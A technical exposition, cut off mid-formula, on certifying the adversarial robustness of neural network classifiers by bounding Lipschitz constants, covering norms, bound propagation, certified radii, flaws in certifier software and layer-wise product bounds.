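# Certifying neural networks by bounding their Lipschitz constants

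## What a Lipschitz constant measures and what a certificate requires

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class from an input, such as an image, and predicts the class with the highest score. In many trained networks, a change too small for a person to notice can flip the prediction. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Known attacks can find some adversarial examples, but when they fail, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no change below a stated size can alter the prediction.

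One way to construct such a proof is to use the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down the condition in 1864 while working on Fourier series. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount that early work on adversarial examples already treated a network as a cascade of layers, bounded how much the layers could amplify a perturbation, and found the bounds to be very large. They also point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Finding the exact value is computationally hard, so most work in this field focuses on proving upper bounds.

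### The constant depends on the choice of norms

To say how fast the output changes, we first need a way to measure a change. Nearly all the literature uses one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. The same change can have very different sizes in these norms. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image shifts by 0.1, the change has size 78.4 in ℓ1, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

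Now fix a norm α for inputs and a norm β for outputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) of the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖β / ‖x − y‖α

over all pairs of different inputs x and y. The two norms need not match; Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the definition for any pair ℓp and ℓq. A constant quoted without its norms is incomplete, and comparing an ℓ2 constant with an ℓ∞ constant for the same network tells a reader little.

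The constant is global when the pairs range over all possible inputs, and local when both inputs in each pair must lie in a given region, typically a small ball around one input. The local constant can't exceed the global one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that it is often much smaller, because the global constant has to hold even for distant pairs of inputs. However, a local constant covers only perturbations that stay inside its region.

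In either case, the Lipschitz constant describes the network's scores. The predicted class has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from one label to another at a decision boundary, and no function with a jump is Lipschitz.

For a linear layer x ↦ Wx + b the constant is easy to write down. The bias b cancels in the difference, which leaves the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. Mathematicians call this factor the induced norm of W. If inputs and outputs use the same norm, it takes these forms (the last column works out the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5)):

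| Norm for inputs and outputs | Norm of the matrix W | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest sum of absolute values down a column | 9 |
| ℓ2 | largest singular value, or spectral norm | about 6.71 |
| ℓ∞ | largest sum of absolute values along a row | 7 |

For a single linear score such as 3x₁ + 4x₂, the matrix is a row vector and the output change is measured by its absolute value. The Lipschitz constant is then the *dual* norm of the row, which is the largest absolute entry for ℓ1 inputs (here 4), the Euclidean length for ℓ2 inputs (5), and the sum of absolute entries for ℓ∞ inputs (7). The swap between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ often causes confusion. The ℓ∞ constant is a sum because the ℓ∞ norm lets an adversary move every coordinate a little, so the effects of all the coefficients add up.

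### Two networks small enough to check by hand

A network applies, between linear layers, a nonlinear function to each neuron. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope at a given input, either 0 or 1, is called the neuron's gate.

Two networks with one input, two hidden neurons and one output serve as test cases throughout. The ramp is

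f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which is 0 for negative x, climbs to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. The split identity is

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

a roundabout way of returning the input unchanged. Their parameters are as follows, with the rows of each matrix separated by semicolons:

| | First weights W₁ | First biases b₁ | Output weights W₂ | Output bias b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
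| Ramp | [1; 1] | [0; −1] | [1, −1] | 0 |
| Split identity | [1; −1] | [0; 0] | [1, −1] | 0 |

Both networks have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Each has a single input and a single output, so all the usual norms reduce to the absolute value and the choice of norm does not affect the constant. If a method reports a bound above 1 for either network, the excess is looseness in the method.

### From pairs of points to derivatives

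The definition is awkward to compute with because it compares all pairs of inputs. For a smooth function, the constant equals the largest norm that the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) attains anywhere in the region.

A ReLU network generally has no Jacobian at inputs where some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, because the function can have a kink there. The Clarke Jacobian is defined at every input, as a set of matrices. The set contains the limits of the ordinary Jacobians at differentiable points approaching that input, along with all weighted averages of those limits.

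For a single ReLU, the Clarke Jacobian is {0} at negative inputs, {1} at positive inputs, and the interval [0, 1] at zero. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the local Lipschitz constant still equals the largest induced norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobian over the region, for any choice of norms.

The ratio in the definition cannot exceed the largest Jacobian norm. Along the straight line from x to y, each short step changes the output by at most that norm times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the norm times ‖x − y‖. The ratio can also come as close to the largest norm as desired. At a point where the Jacobian's norm is close enough to the maximum, a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most gives a pair of points whose ratio is that close. The weighted averages at the kinks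 do not raise the maximum, since the norm of a weighted average of matrices never exceeds the largest of their norms.

Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open region, but the straight-line argument requires a convex region, so that the line between any two points stays inside it. Luo and colleagues state this condition explicitly for the smooth case. Without convexity, the theorem can fail. For example, a function equal to 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has slope zero at every point of the region, yet its value differs between the two intervals. The balls and boxes used in robustness certification are convex, so they meet the condition.

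Software can also return the wrong derivative at a kink. Away from kinks, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of a ReLU network as a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of gates between each pair. For the two small networks this is W₂ D W₁, where D holds the two gates. At a kink the software has to assign the gate a value, and TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, showed that both libraries therefore return a derivative of 0 at x = 0 for the split identity, when the correct value is 1. Using ½ instead fixes this case but gives the wrong derivative for ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. The error can also be an overestimate. When Jordan and Dimakis write the identity as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), PyTorch returns 2 at zero.

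Jordan and Dimakis proved that the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian for all ReLU networks outside a set of measure zero in the space of weights, provided that each gate at a kink may take any value from 0 to 1. The split identity is an exception because both its neurons switch at the same point. The upper bound still holds for such exceptions, because letting every gate at a kink take any value in that range can only add matrices to the Clarke Jacobian, so the largest norm over the enlarged set is at least the true constant.

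### Why a certificate needs an upper bound

Suppose the predicted class leads its closest rival by 1, and the Lipschitz constant of that lead is 10. The lead cannot vanish within a distance of less than 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1. Overestimating the constant as 20 would give a radius of 0.05, which is still valid but understates the network's robustness. If the constant were underestimated as 5, the radius would be 0.2, which is not a valid guarantee because the prediction might already flip at a distance only slightly above 0.1.

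Luo and colleagues note that an earlier paper reported a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, when the exact value is ¼. Certificates that used 1 remain valid because it is still an upper bound.

A Lipschitz constant is easier to underestimate than to bound from above. For any two inputs, the ratio of output change to input change is at most the true constant, and so is the norm of the Jacobian at any differentiable point. Taking the largest value over a million sampled points still gives only a lower bound, because the function may be steeper between the samples. A proof of an upper bound has to account for every point in the region.

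Statistical extrapolation from sampled gradients does not produce a certificate. CLEVER, a scoring method from 2018, samples gradients at random points and fits a distribution to estimate the maximum gradient norm. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, which rounds each input to one of many closely spaced levels, with very short, steep ramps between the steps. Almost every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER's estimate indicates extreme robustness, although the network behind the staircase is as sensitive as before.

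No correction factor can safely be applied to CLEVER's estimates, because their error has no consistent direction. In tests by Jordan and Dimakis, the estimates were on average below the exact constant for networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and above it for networks trained on synthetic data. Here, "bound" therefore means a number with a proof that it is at least the constant, and "estimate" means a number without such a proof.

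### Enclosing the output between two linear functions

Linear bound propagation, a strong competitor to Lipschitz bounds, bounds the network's output directly rather than its slope. It finds two linear functions of the input, one that stays below the output over a chosen region and one that stays above it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the approach as the basis of state-of-the-art neural network verification. Its standard form goes back to CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

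The computation begins with a range for each neuron. Interval arithmetic, run forward from the input region, gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the value z that enters the neuron. If l ≥ 0 the neuron passes z through everywhere in the region, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero everywhere. Such a neuron is stable, and the method treats it exactly. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and two lines take the place of its kinked graph. The upper line joins the endpoints of the graph:

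ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

Substitution then runs backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. Replacing each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line, gives an upper bound that is linear in the previous layer. Repeating this step back to the input x gives a bound of the form a·x + c. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, the largest value of this bound is a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the dual norm of a. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound.

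Even for a single neuron, the choice of lower line can make a bound loose. Take the output 2 − ReLU(z), where z = x + 1 and x lies between −2 and 2. The neuron is unstable because z ranges from −1 to 3, and its upper line is ¾(z + 1). Since the neuron's output weight is negative, the lower bound on the output uses this upper line. The bound is 2 − ¾(x + 2), which falls to −1 at x = 2 and matches the true minimum. The upper bound on the output uses the lower line, αz. With α = 1 it is 2 − (x + 1), which reaches 3 at x = −2, although the true maximum is 2. With α = 0 the bound is 2, which equals the true maximum.

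Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, this rule gives the worse slope. A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers.

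The ranges affect the bound as much as the slopes do. Narrower ranges leave fewer unstable neurons and bring the lines around each remaining one closer together, so CROWN repeats the backward pass for the neurons of every hidden layer before it bounds the output. For m layers of n neurons each, the computation grows as m²n³. A larger ball widens the ranges and requires new lines, so Zhang and colleagues find the largest ball they can certify by binary search over ε, recomputing the bounds at each step.

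LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their tool, like other leading verifiers, computes in floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

The coefficients a are not a Lipschitz bound, because a function can zigzag steeply within a narrow band between two lines. Bounding the slope with this technique requires propagating linear bounds through the computation of the Jacobian as well, as Shi and colleagues do.

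## From a Lipschitz bound and a margin to a certified radius

Dividing the predicted class's lead by a Lipschitz bound on that lead gives a certified radius. Many methods instead bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. This bound also gives a certified radius, but the calculation has to allow for perturbations that lower one score while raising another.

Write F(x) for the score vector, i for the predicted class at x, and M for the margin, which is the score of class i minus the highest score of any other class. Let L be a Lipschitz bound on F, with the ℓp norm measuring both inputs and outputs. Then no perturbation with an ℓp norm below

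M / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

can change the prediction. Brau and colleagues give the formula in this general form. The factor 2^(1/q) equals 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

### The proof for ℓ2

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the ℓ2 case in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let δ be a perturbation and let Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the resulting change in the scores. Since L is a Lipschitz bound, ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

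Before the perturbation, class i leads every rival class j by at least M. The perturbation changes this lead by Δᵢ − Δⱼ, so the new lead is at least M − (|Δᵢ| + |Δⱼ|).

It remains to bound the sum in brackets. For any two numbers a and b,

(|a| + |b|)² ≤ 2(a² + b²),

because the right side minus the left side equals (|a| − |b|)², which is never negative. Therefore |Δᵢ| + |Δⱼ| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 L‖δ‖₂, and the new lead is at least M − √2 L‖δ‖₂. This is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ < M/(√2 L). The argument works for every rival, so class i still has the highest score.

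For the other norms, only the inequality for a and b changes. In ℓ∞, one score can fall by as much as L‖δ‖∞ while the other rises by the same amount, so the factor is 2. In ℓ1, the two movements add up to at most L‖δ‖₁, so the factor is 1.

The inequality on ‖δ‖₂ must be strict because two scores can tie at exactly the certified radius, and the prediction then depends on how the software breaks ties.

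### Bounding each score difference separately

If L is all that is known about the network, the factor √2 cannot be improved, because two scores may move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In many networks, though, the steepest change raises several scores together, and that does not threaten the prediction. A bound on the difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ ignores such shared movements. If Kᵢⱼ is a Lipschitz bound on this difference, the certified radius is the smallest value of

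(Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Kᵢⱼ

over all rival classes j.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove this version and a simpler one in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). The simpler version bounds each score separately and uses the sum Kᵢ + Kⱼ, which can be larger than √2 L. For example, if a network's two scores are L times the first input coordinate and L times the second, each score has constant L. The sum is then 2L, but the ℓ2 constant of their difference is only √2 L.

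Suppose the margin is 3 and L = 10 in ℓ2. The first formula gives a radius of 3/(√2 · 10) ≈ 0.212. If the difference between the top two scores has a Lipschitz bound of 8, the ratio for that pair is 3/8 = 0.375. A class other than the runner-up can determine the radius. If a third class trails by 4 and its difference has a bound of 12, its ratio is 4/12 ≈ 0.333, which is smaller and therefore becomes the certified radius.

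The last layer offers a cheap way to obtain these pairwise bounds. In most classifiers it is linear, so each score is the product of a weight row wᵢ with the features h(x) that the earlier layers compute, plus a bias. A difference of two scores changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (h(x + δ) − h(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ times the change in the features. If L_sub is an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound for everything before the last layer, then

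Kᵢⱼ = L_sub · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂

is a valid bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues state this refinement as a second proposition and use it in all their experiments.

The refinement is never worse than bounding the last layer by its spectral norm and applying the factor √2, and it can be much better. If the last layer is the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5) from the earlier table of norms, its spectral norm is 6.71, and multiplying by √2 gives 9.49. The difference of the rows is (3, −1), which has length 3.16, so the certified radius is three times as large. The matrix stretches most in a direction that raises both scores equally, and the spectral norm includes this stretching, which cannot change the prediction.

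### Converting a radius to another norm

An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ perturbations. If each of d coordinates changes by at most r, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most √d · r, so dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius. For a 784-pixel image, √d is 28, so the radius of 0.212 becomes 0.0076, or just under two brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ radius is also an ℓ2 radius of the same size, because the ℓ∞ norm never exceeds the ℓ2 norm.

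Converting radii between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can reverse a comparison between two methods. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network for large certificates and reached a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02. This rules out any single-pixel attack for more than half of the test images, because one pixel can change by at most 1. The same radius converts to only 0.036 in ℓ∞. Kolter and Wong, using the same architecture and a method built for ℓ∞, had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples. Their guarantee is much stronger in ℓ∞, but it converts to an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1.

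For a fixed ℓ2 radius, the converted ℓ∞ radius shrinks as the number of input values grows. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 input values per image, and researchers commonly certify it at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Dividing by √3,072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65 of a brightness level, so the converted certificate does not cover a change of one level in every value.

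Computing an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound directly avoids the division by √d, but the bound itself may be loose. Leino and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' norms. They found that the ℓ∞ version of this bound was loose and kept to ℓ2.

### Certificates from a local constant

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, certify with local constants. Let Kᵢⱼ(R) bound the Lipschitz constant of Fᵢ − Fⱼ over the ball of radius R around x. Since this bound holds only inside the ball, the certified radius is the smaller of two numbers:

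- R itself;
- the smallest value of (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Kᵢⱼ(R) over all rivals j.

Any R gives a valid certificate, so the best choice is the one that gives the largest certified radius. The certified radius cannot exceed R, so a small ball limits it. A large ball may include steeper parts of the network, which raises Kᵢⱼ(R) and lowers the ratio.

The ramp network shows both effects. Suppose it predicts the first of two classes wherever f(x) is above ½, so that the lead is f(x) − ½. At x = 3 the lead is ½ and the global Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certified radius is ½. The decision boundary is actually 2.5 away, at x = ½.

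For any R up to 2, the ball around x = 3 stays on the flat part of the ramp, so the local constant is 0, the ratio is infinite, and the certificate is R. Without the cap at R, the infinite ratio would wrongly certify the input against perturbations of every size. Once R exceeds 2, the ball includes part of the slope, the constant jumps to 1, and the ratio falls back to ½. The best choice is R = 2, which certifies a radius of 2.

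Hein and Andriushchenko argue that good classifiers should be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. A global Lipschitz constant reflects only the transitions. In their experiments, on networks with one hidden layer and a smooth approximation of the ReLU, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For a linear classifier, their certified radius is exact because it equals the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

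The theorem is stated for scores with continuous derivatives, but the argument needs only a valid Lipschitz bound on the ball, so it also covers ReLU networks. If inputs have a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound need only hold on the part of the ball within that range.

Local constants require more computation because the bound must be recomputed for every input. For deep networks, this means bounding the Jacobian over the ball around that input. A global bound is computed once, after which each certificate takes only a few comparisons and divisions.

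### Stability and correctness

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network confidently misclassifies a truck as a ship, the certificate shows only that the network will also classify every image within the certified radius as a ship.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. Some papers call it verified-robust accuracy. It can be much lower than the share of inputs that have a certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test images had a certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.141 but certified accuracy was 35.95%, so more than a fifth of the certificates were for wrong predictions.

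Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the network is both correct and robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at ℓ2 radius 1.58, and the network withstood a standard attack on 81.9%. The 19.1% of images that withstood the attack but were not certified may or may not have adversarial examples within that radius.

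### Errors in the software that issues certificates

The proofs above assume that L is an upper bound and that the arithmetic is exact, but programs can violate both assumptions. Tobler and colleagues examined the code that Leino's group released and found three ways to make it certify predictions that were not robust.

The first was a programming error in computing spectral norms. The code used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix and its transpose and rescales the result. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before each rescaling. When a layer's weights are small, this addition can exceed the length, and the computed norm comes out too low.

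To exploit the error, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the product of the two layers' norms unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

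The second error concerned ties. The code compares the top score with the highest score that any other class could reach within the radius. When it excluded the predicted class from the other classes, it also excluded every class with an equal score. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the code certified the output at any radius, even though the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs by gradient descent.

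Only the third flaw came from rounding. In a tiny network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz bound was 0, so the code certified every output at every radius.

These are mainly security problems, since an attacker has to supply unusual weights or a specially crafted input. On three networks trained by the usual procedure, the original code certified at most 0.3 percentage points more test images than Tobler and colleagues' replacement.

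They also object to power iteration itself, even in correct code. At every step it returns the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular vector, and this can never exceed the spectral norm. Stopping early therefore gives an underestimate. Their replacement uses Gram iteration, a method from 2023 that approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After n steps it takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is at least the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking n square roots. For the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.7082, the two methods give these values, with power iteration starting from the vector (1, 0):

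| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.4031 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7041 | 6.7083 |

Power iteration can still support a probabilistic guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to its result and show that, with 128 random starting vectors, the largest corrected value is below the true norm with probability under 10⁻¹².

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs take a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as axioms. The program computes with exact fractions, but to keep the numbers manageable, it cuts entries to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error to the final norm.

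On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the certifier certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, while the original code certified 95.76%. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

The proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every layer, so its scores can differ from those in the proof. A proven limit on the rounding error would fix this. If every computed score lies within e of its exact value throughout the ball, subtracting 4e from the computed margin before dividing is enough, because rounding can shift the difference between two scores by up to 2e at the original input and another 2e at the perturbed one. Tobler and colleagues leave proving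 such a limit to future work.

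## Multiplying the norms of the layers, and why the product is loose

The fastest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Suppose one layer multiplies distances by at most A, and the next by at most B. The first sends two inputs x and y to points at most A‖x − y‖ apart, and the second sends those to points at most BA‖x − y‖ apart, so BA is a Lipschitz bound for the pair. Repeating the argument for each remaining layer gives a bound for the whole network.

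A ReLU layer contributes a factor of 1, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Biases cancel, as they do for a single layer. For weight matrices W₁, …, Wₘ this leaves the product bound

L ≤ ‖Wₘ‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

It holds in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and in ℓ2 the factors are the spectral norms of the matrices.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied this bound in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that first drew attention to adversarial examples. The norms they report for AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, multiply to about 790,000. They caution that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), Scaman and Virmaux credit them with the first Lipschitz bound for a neural network, but *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) traces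 products of weight norms back to Bartlett in 1996.

The bound is still widely used. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular choice for large networks. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) rescales each weight matrix during training to keep its spectral norm below a chosen limit, which caps the product in advance.

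For the ramp, both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is √2 · √2 = 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, so using the product halves every certified radius.

The proof uses only one property of the activation function, that it never increases distances. The absolute value also has this property. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value in the ramp, while keeping the same weights and biases, gives |x| − |x − 1|, which has slope 2 between 0 and 1. The product bound is exact for that network, so any tighter bound for ReLU networks has to use another property of ReLU.

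### Where the product loses accuracy

The product of the layer norms overestimates the ramp's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 2, because two effects each contribute a factor of √2. The first layer turns an input change of 1 into the vector (1, 1), which has length √2. For inputs between 0 and 1, the second neuron's gate is closed, so the ReLU layer shortens this vector to (1, 0), which has length 1. The output layer stretches by √2 only along the direction (1, −1). Since (1, 0) lies at 45 degrees to that direction, the output changes by 1 instead of √2.

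Even in a network with no gates, the product of the norms can be loose because different layers can stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they multiply both coordinates by 10, which makes the network's Lipschitz constant 10.

As Scaman and Virmaux point out, the product is exact only if the signal leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the activation functions between layers do not alter it. Even a modest overestimate at each layer compounds quickly. If each layer's norm is 1.5 times its actual effect, the bound after ten layers is too large by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

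Scaman and Virmaux also work out how much a typical layer might lose. They consider an idealized network in which each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others. Let u be the unit vector along which the signal leaves one layer, and v the unit vector that the next layer stretches most. With every gate open, the share of the signal that gets through is |u · v|, which is close to zero in a wide layer because positive and negative terms uᵢvᵢ cancel.

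Closing the gates of all neurons with negative terms prevents the cancellation and lets more signal through, but the share still tends to only 1/π, or about 0.32. This is because the absolute values |uᵢvᵢ| add up to about 2/π in a wide layer, and the positive terms make up half of this sum. A network with five linear layers has four ReLU layers between them, so the product would be too large by a factor of at least π⁴, or about 97.

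Real weight matrices rarely have one such dominant direction. Scaman and Virmaux prove a version of the result that depends on the ratio of each matrix's second singular value to its first. If this ratio is 0.1 for every matrix, the guaranteed saving per ReLU layer falls from a factor of 3.14 to about 1.85. If it is 0.5, the theorem does not guarantee any saving.

### SeqLip: searching over the gates

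A more accurate bound accounts for the gates. Away from kinks, the Jacobian of a three-layer network is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ and D₂ contain the gates. The largest norm of this matrix over all gate settings, here called the gate maximum, is a Lipschitz bound. Only gates of exactly 0 or 1 need checking, because the norm is convex in each gate and so reaches its maximum at an endpoint. That still leaves 2⁴⁰ settings, about a trillion, for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

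SeqLip, which Scaman and Virmaux introduced, makes the search smaller by giving each ReLU layer its own problem. It writes the middle matrix as its singular value decomposition, W₂ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. It then splits Σ into two equal factors Σ^½ and assigns one to each side:

‖W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₃D₂UΣ^½‖ · ‖Σ^½VᵀD₁W₁‖.

Each norm on the right involves only one layer's gates, so SeqLip maximizes the two separately and multiplies the maxima. Two layers of 20 neurons now require checking 2 · 2²⁰ gate settings, about two million. The result never exceeds the product bound, since the two norms are at most ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖^½ and ‖W₂‖^½·‖W₁‖. A deeper network has one such factor for every ReLU layer. Splitting the maximization can loosen the bound, because the worst-case signal through W₂ may differ between the two factors.

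Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer on a synthetic function of two inputs. With so few inputs, a fine grid search comes close to the true constant, although it can only underestimate it:

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

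If the grid search values are accurate, the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2 per ReLU layer. At ten layers, SeqLip's bound is almost eight times smaller than the product but still about 144 times too large.

SeqLip's computation time doubles with every neuron added to a layer, so exact search is infeasible at ordinary widths. Greedy SeqLip replaces the search with gradient ascent over the gates, which can stop at a local maximum. For example, the steepest slope of 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 3. With gates d₁ and d₂, the quantity to maximize is |3d₁ − d₂|. Starting from d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.9, gradient ascent closes the first gate, opens the second and stops at a slope of 1.

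Greedy SeqLip therefore gives an estimate rather than a bound. In the small networks where Scaman and Virmaux could check it, the greedy value was within 1% of the exact maximum. For large networks, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which can lower the result further. On AlexNet, the product bound was 36.2 million and the greedy value was 5.45 million, which they call an "upper bound approximation". Their AlexNet weights were different from those Szegedy's group used.

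### Averaging over groups of layers

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, avoid the search over gates. Their bound relies on a ReLU's slope never being negative, unlike the absolute value's. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a short proof.

Any diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1 can be written as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. For two layers this gives

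W₂DW₁ = ½W₂W₁ + ½W₂ZW₁.

Multiplying by Z never lengthens a vector, so the norm of the right side is at most

½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

For the ramp, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, and the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is exact.

With three layers, the same expansion at both ReLU layers produces four terms:

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

Each term corresponds to one way of cutting the chain of layers into groups. The matrices in each group are multiplied before the norm is taken, so opposing effects can cancel. The bound is the average over all groupings, and it lies between the gate maximum and the product bound.

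A network with m linear layers has 2^(m−1) groupings, so evaluating the terms one by one takes time exponential in depth. Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that avoids this. Let θᵢ be the bound for the first i layers. Groupings whose last cut comes after layer i contribute

2^(i−m) · θᵢ · ‖Wₘ…Wᵢ₊₁‖,

and the single grouping with no cuts contributes 2^(1−m) · ‖Wₘ…W₁‖. Adding these contributions gives θₘ. The recursion needs only the norms of products of consecutive matrices, of which there are m(m + 1)/2. For ten layers this means 55 norms instead of 512 terms.

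Combettes and Pesquet tested three-layer networks with random weights, 8 inputs, and layer widths of 10, 6 and 3. On average over 1,000 draws, their averaged bound was 67% of the product bound, and the gate maximum was 45% of it.

Averaging can improve the bound by at most a factor of 2^(m−1), because one of the 2^(m−1) averaged terms is the full product. For ten layers, that limit is 512. In the idealized network with random directions, each ReLU layer passes at most 1/π of the signal, so a factor of 2 per layer would remove only part of the excess.

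For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, Pintore and Després tighten the average further. The norm of a matrix in either case depends only on the absolute values of its entries. Writing |W| for the matrix of absolute values, they show that

‖ |Wₘ| … |W₂| |W₁| ‖

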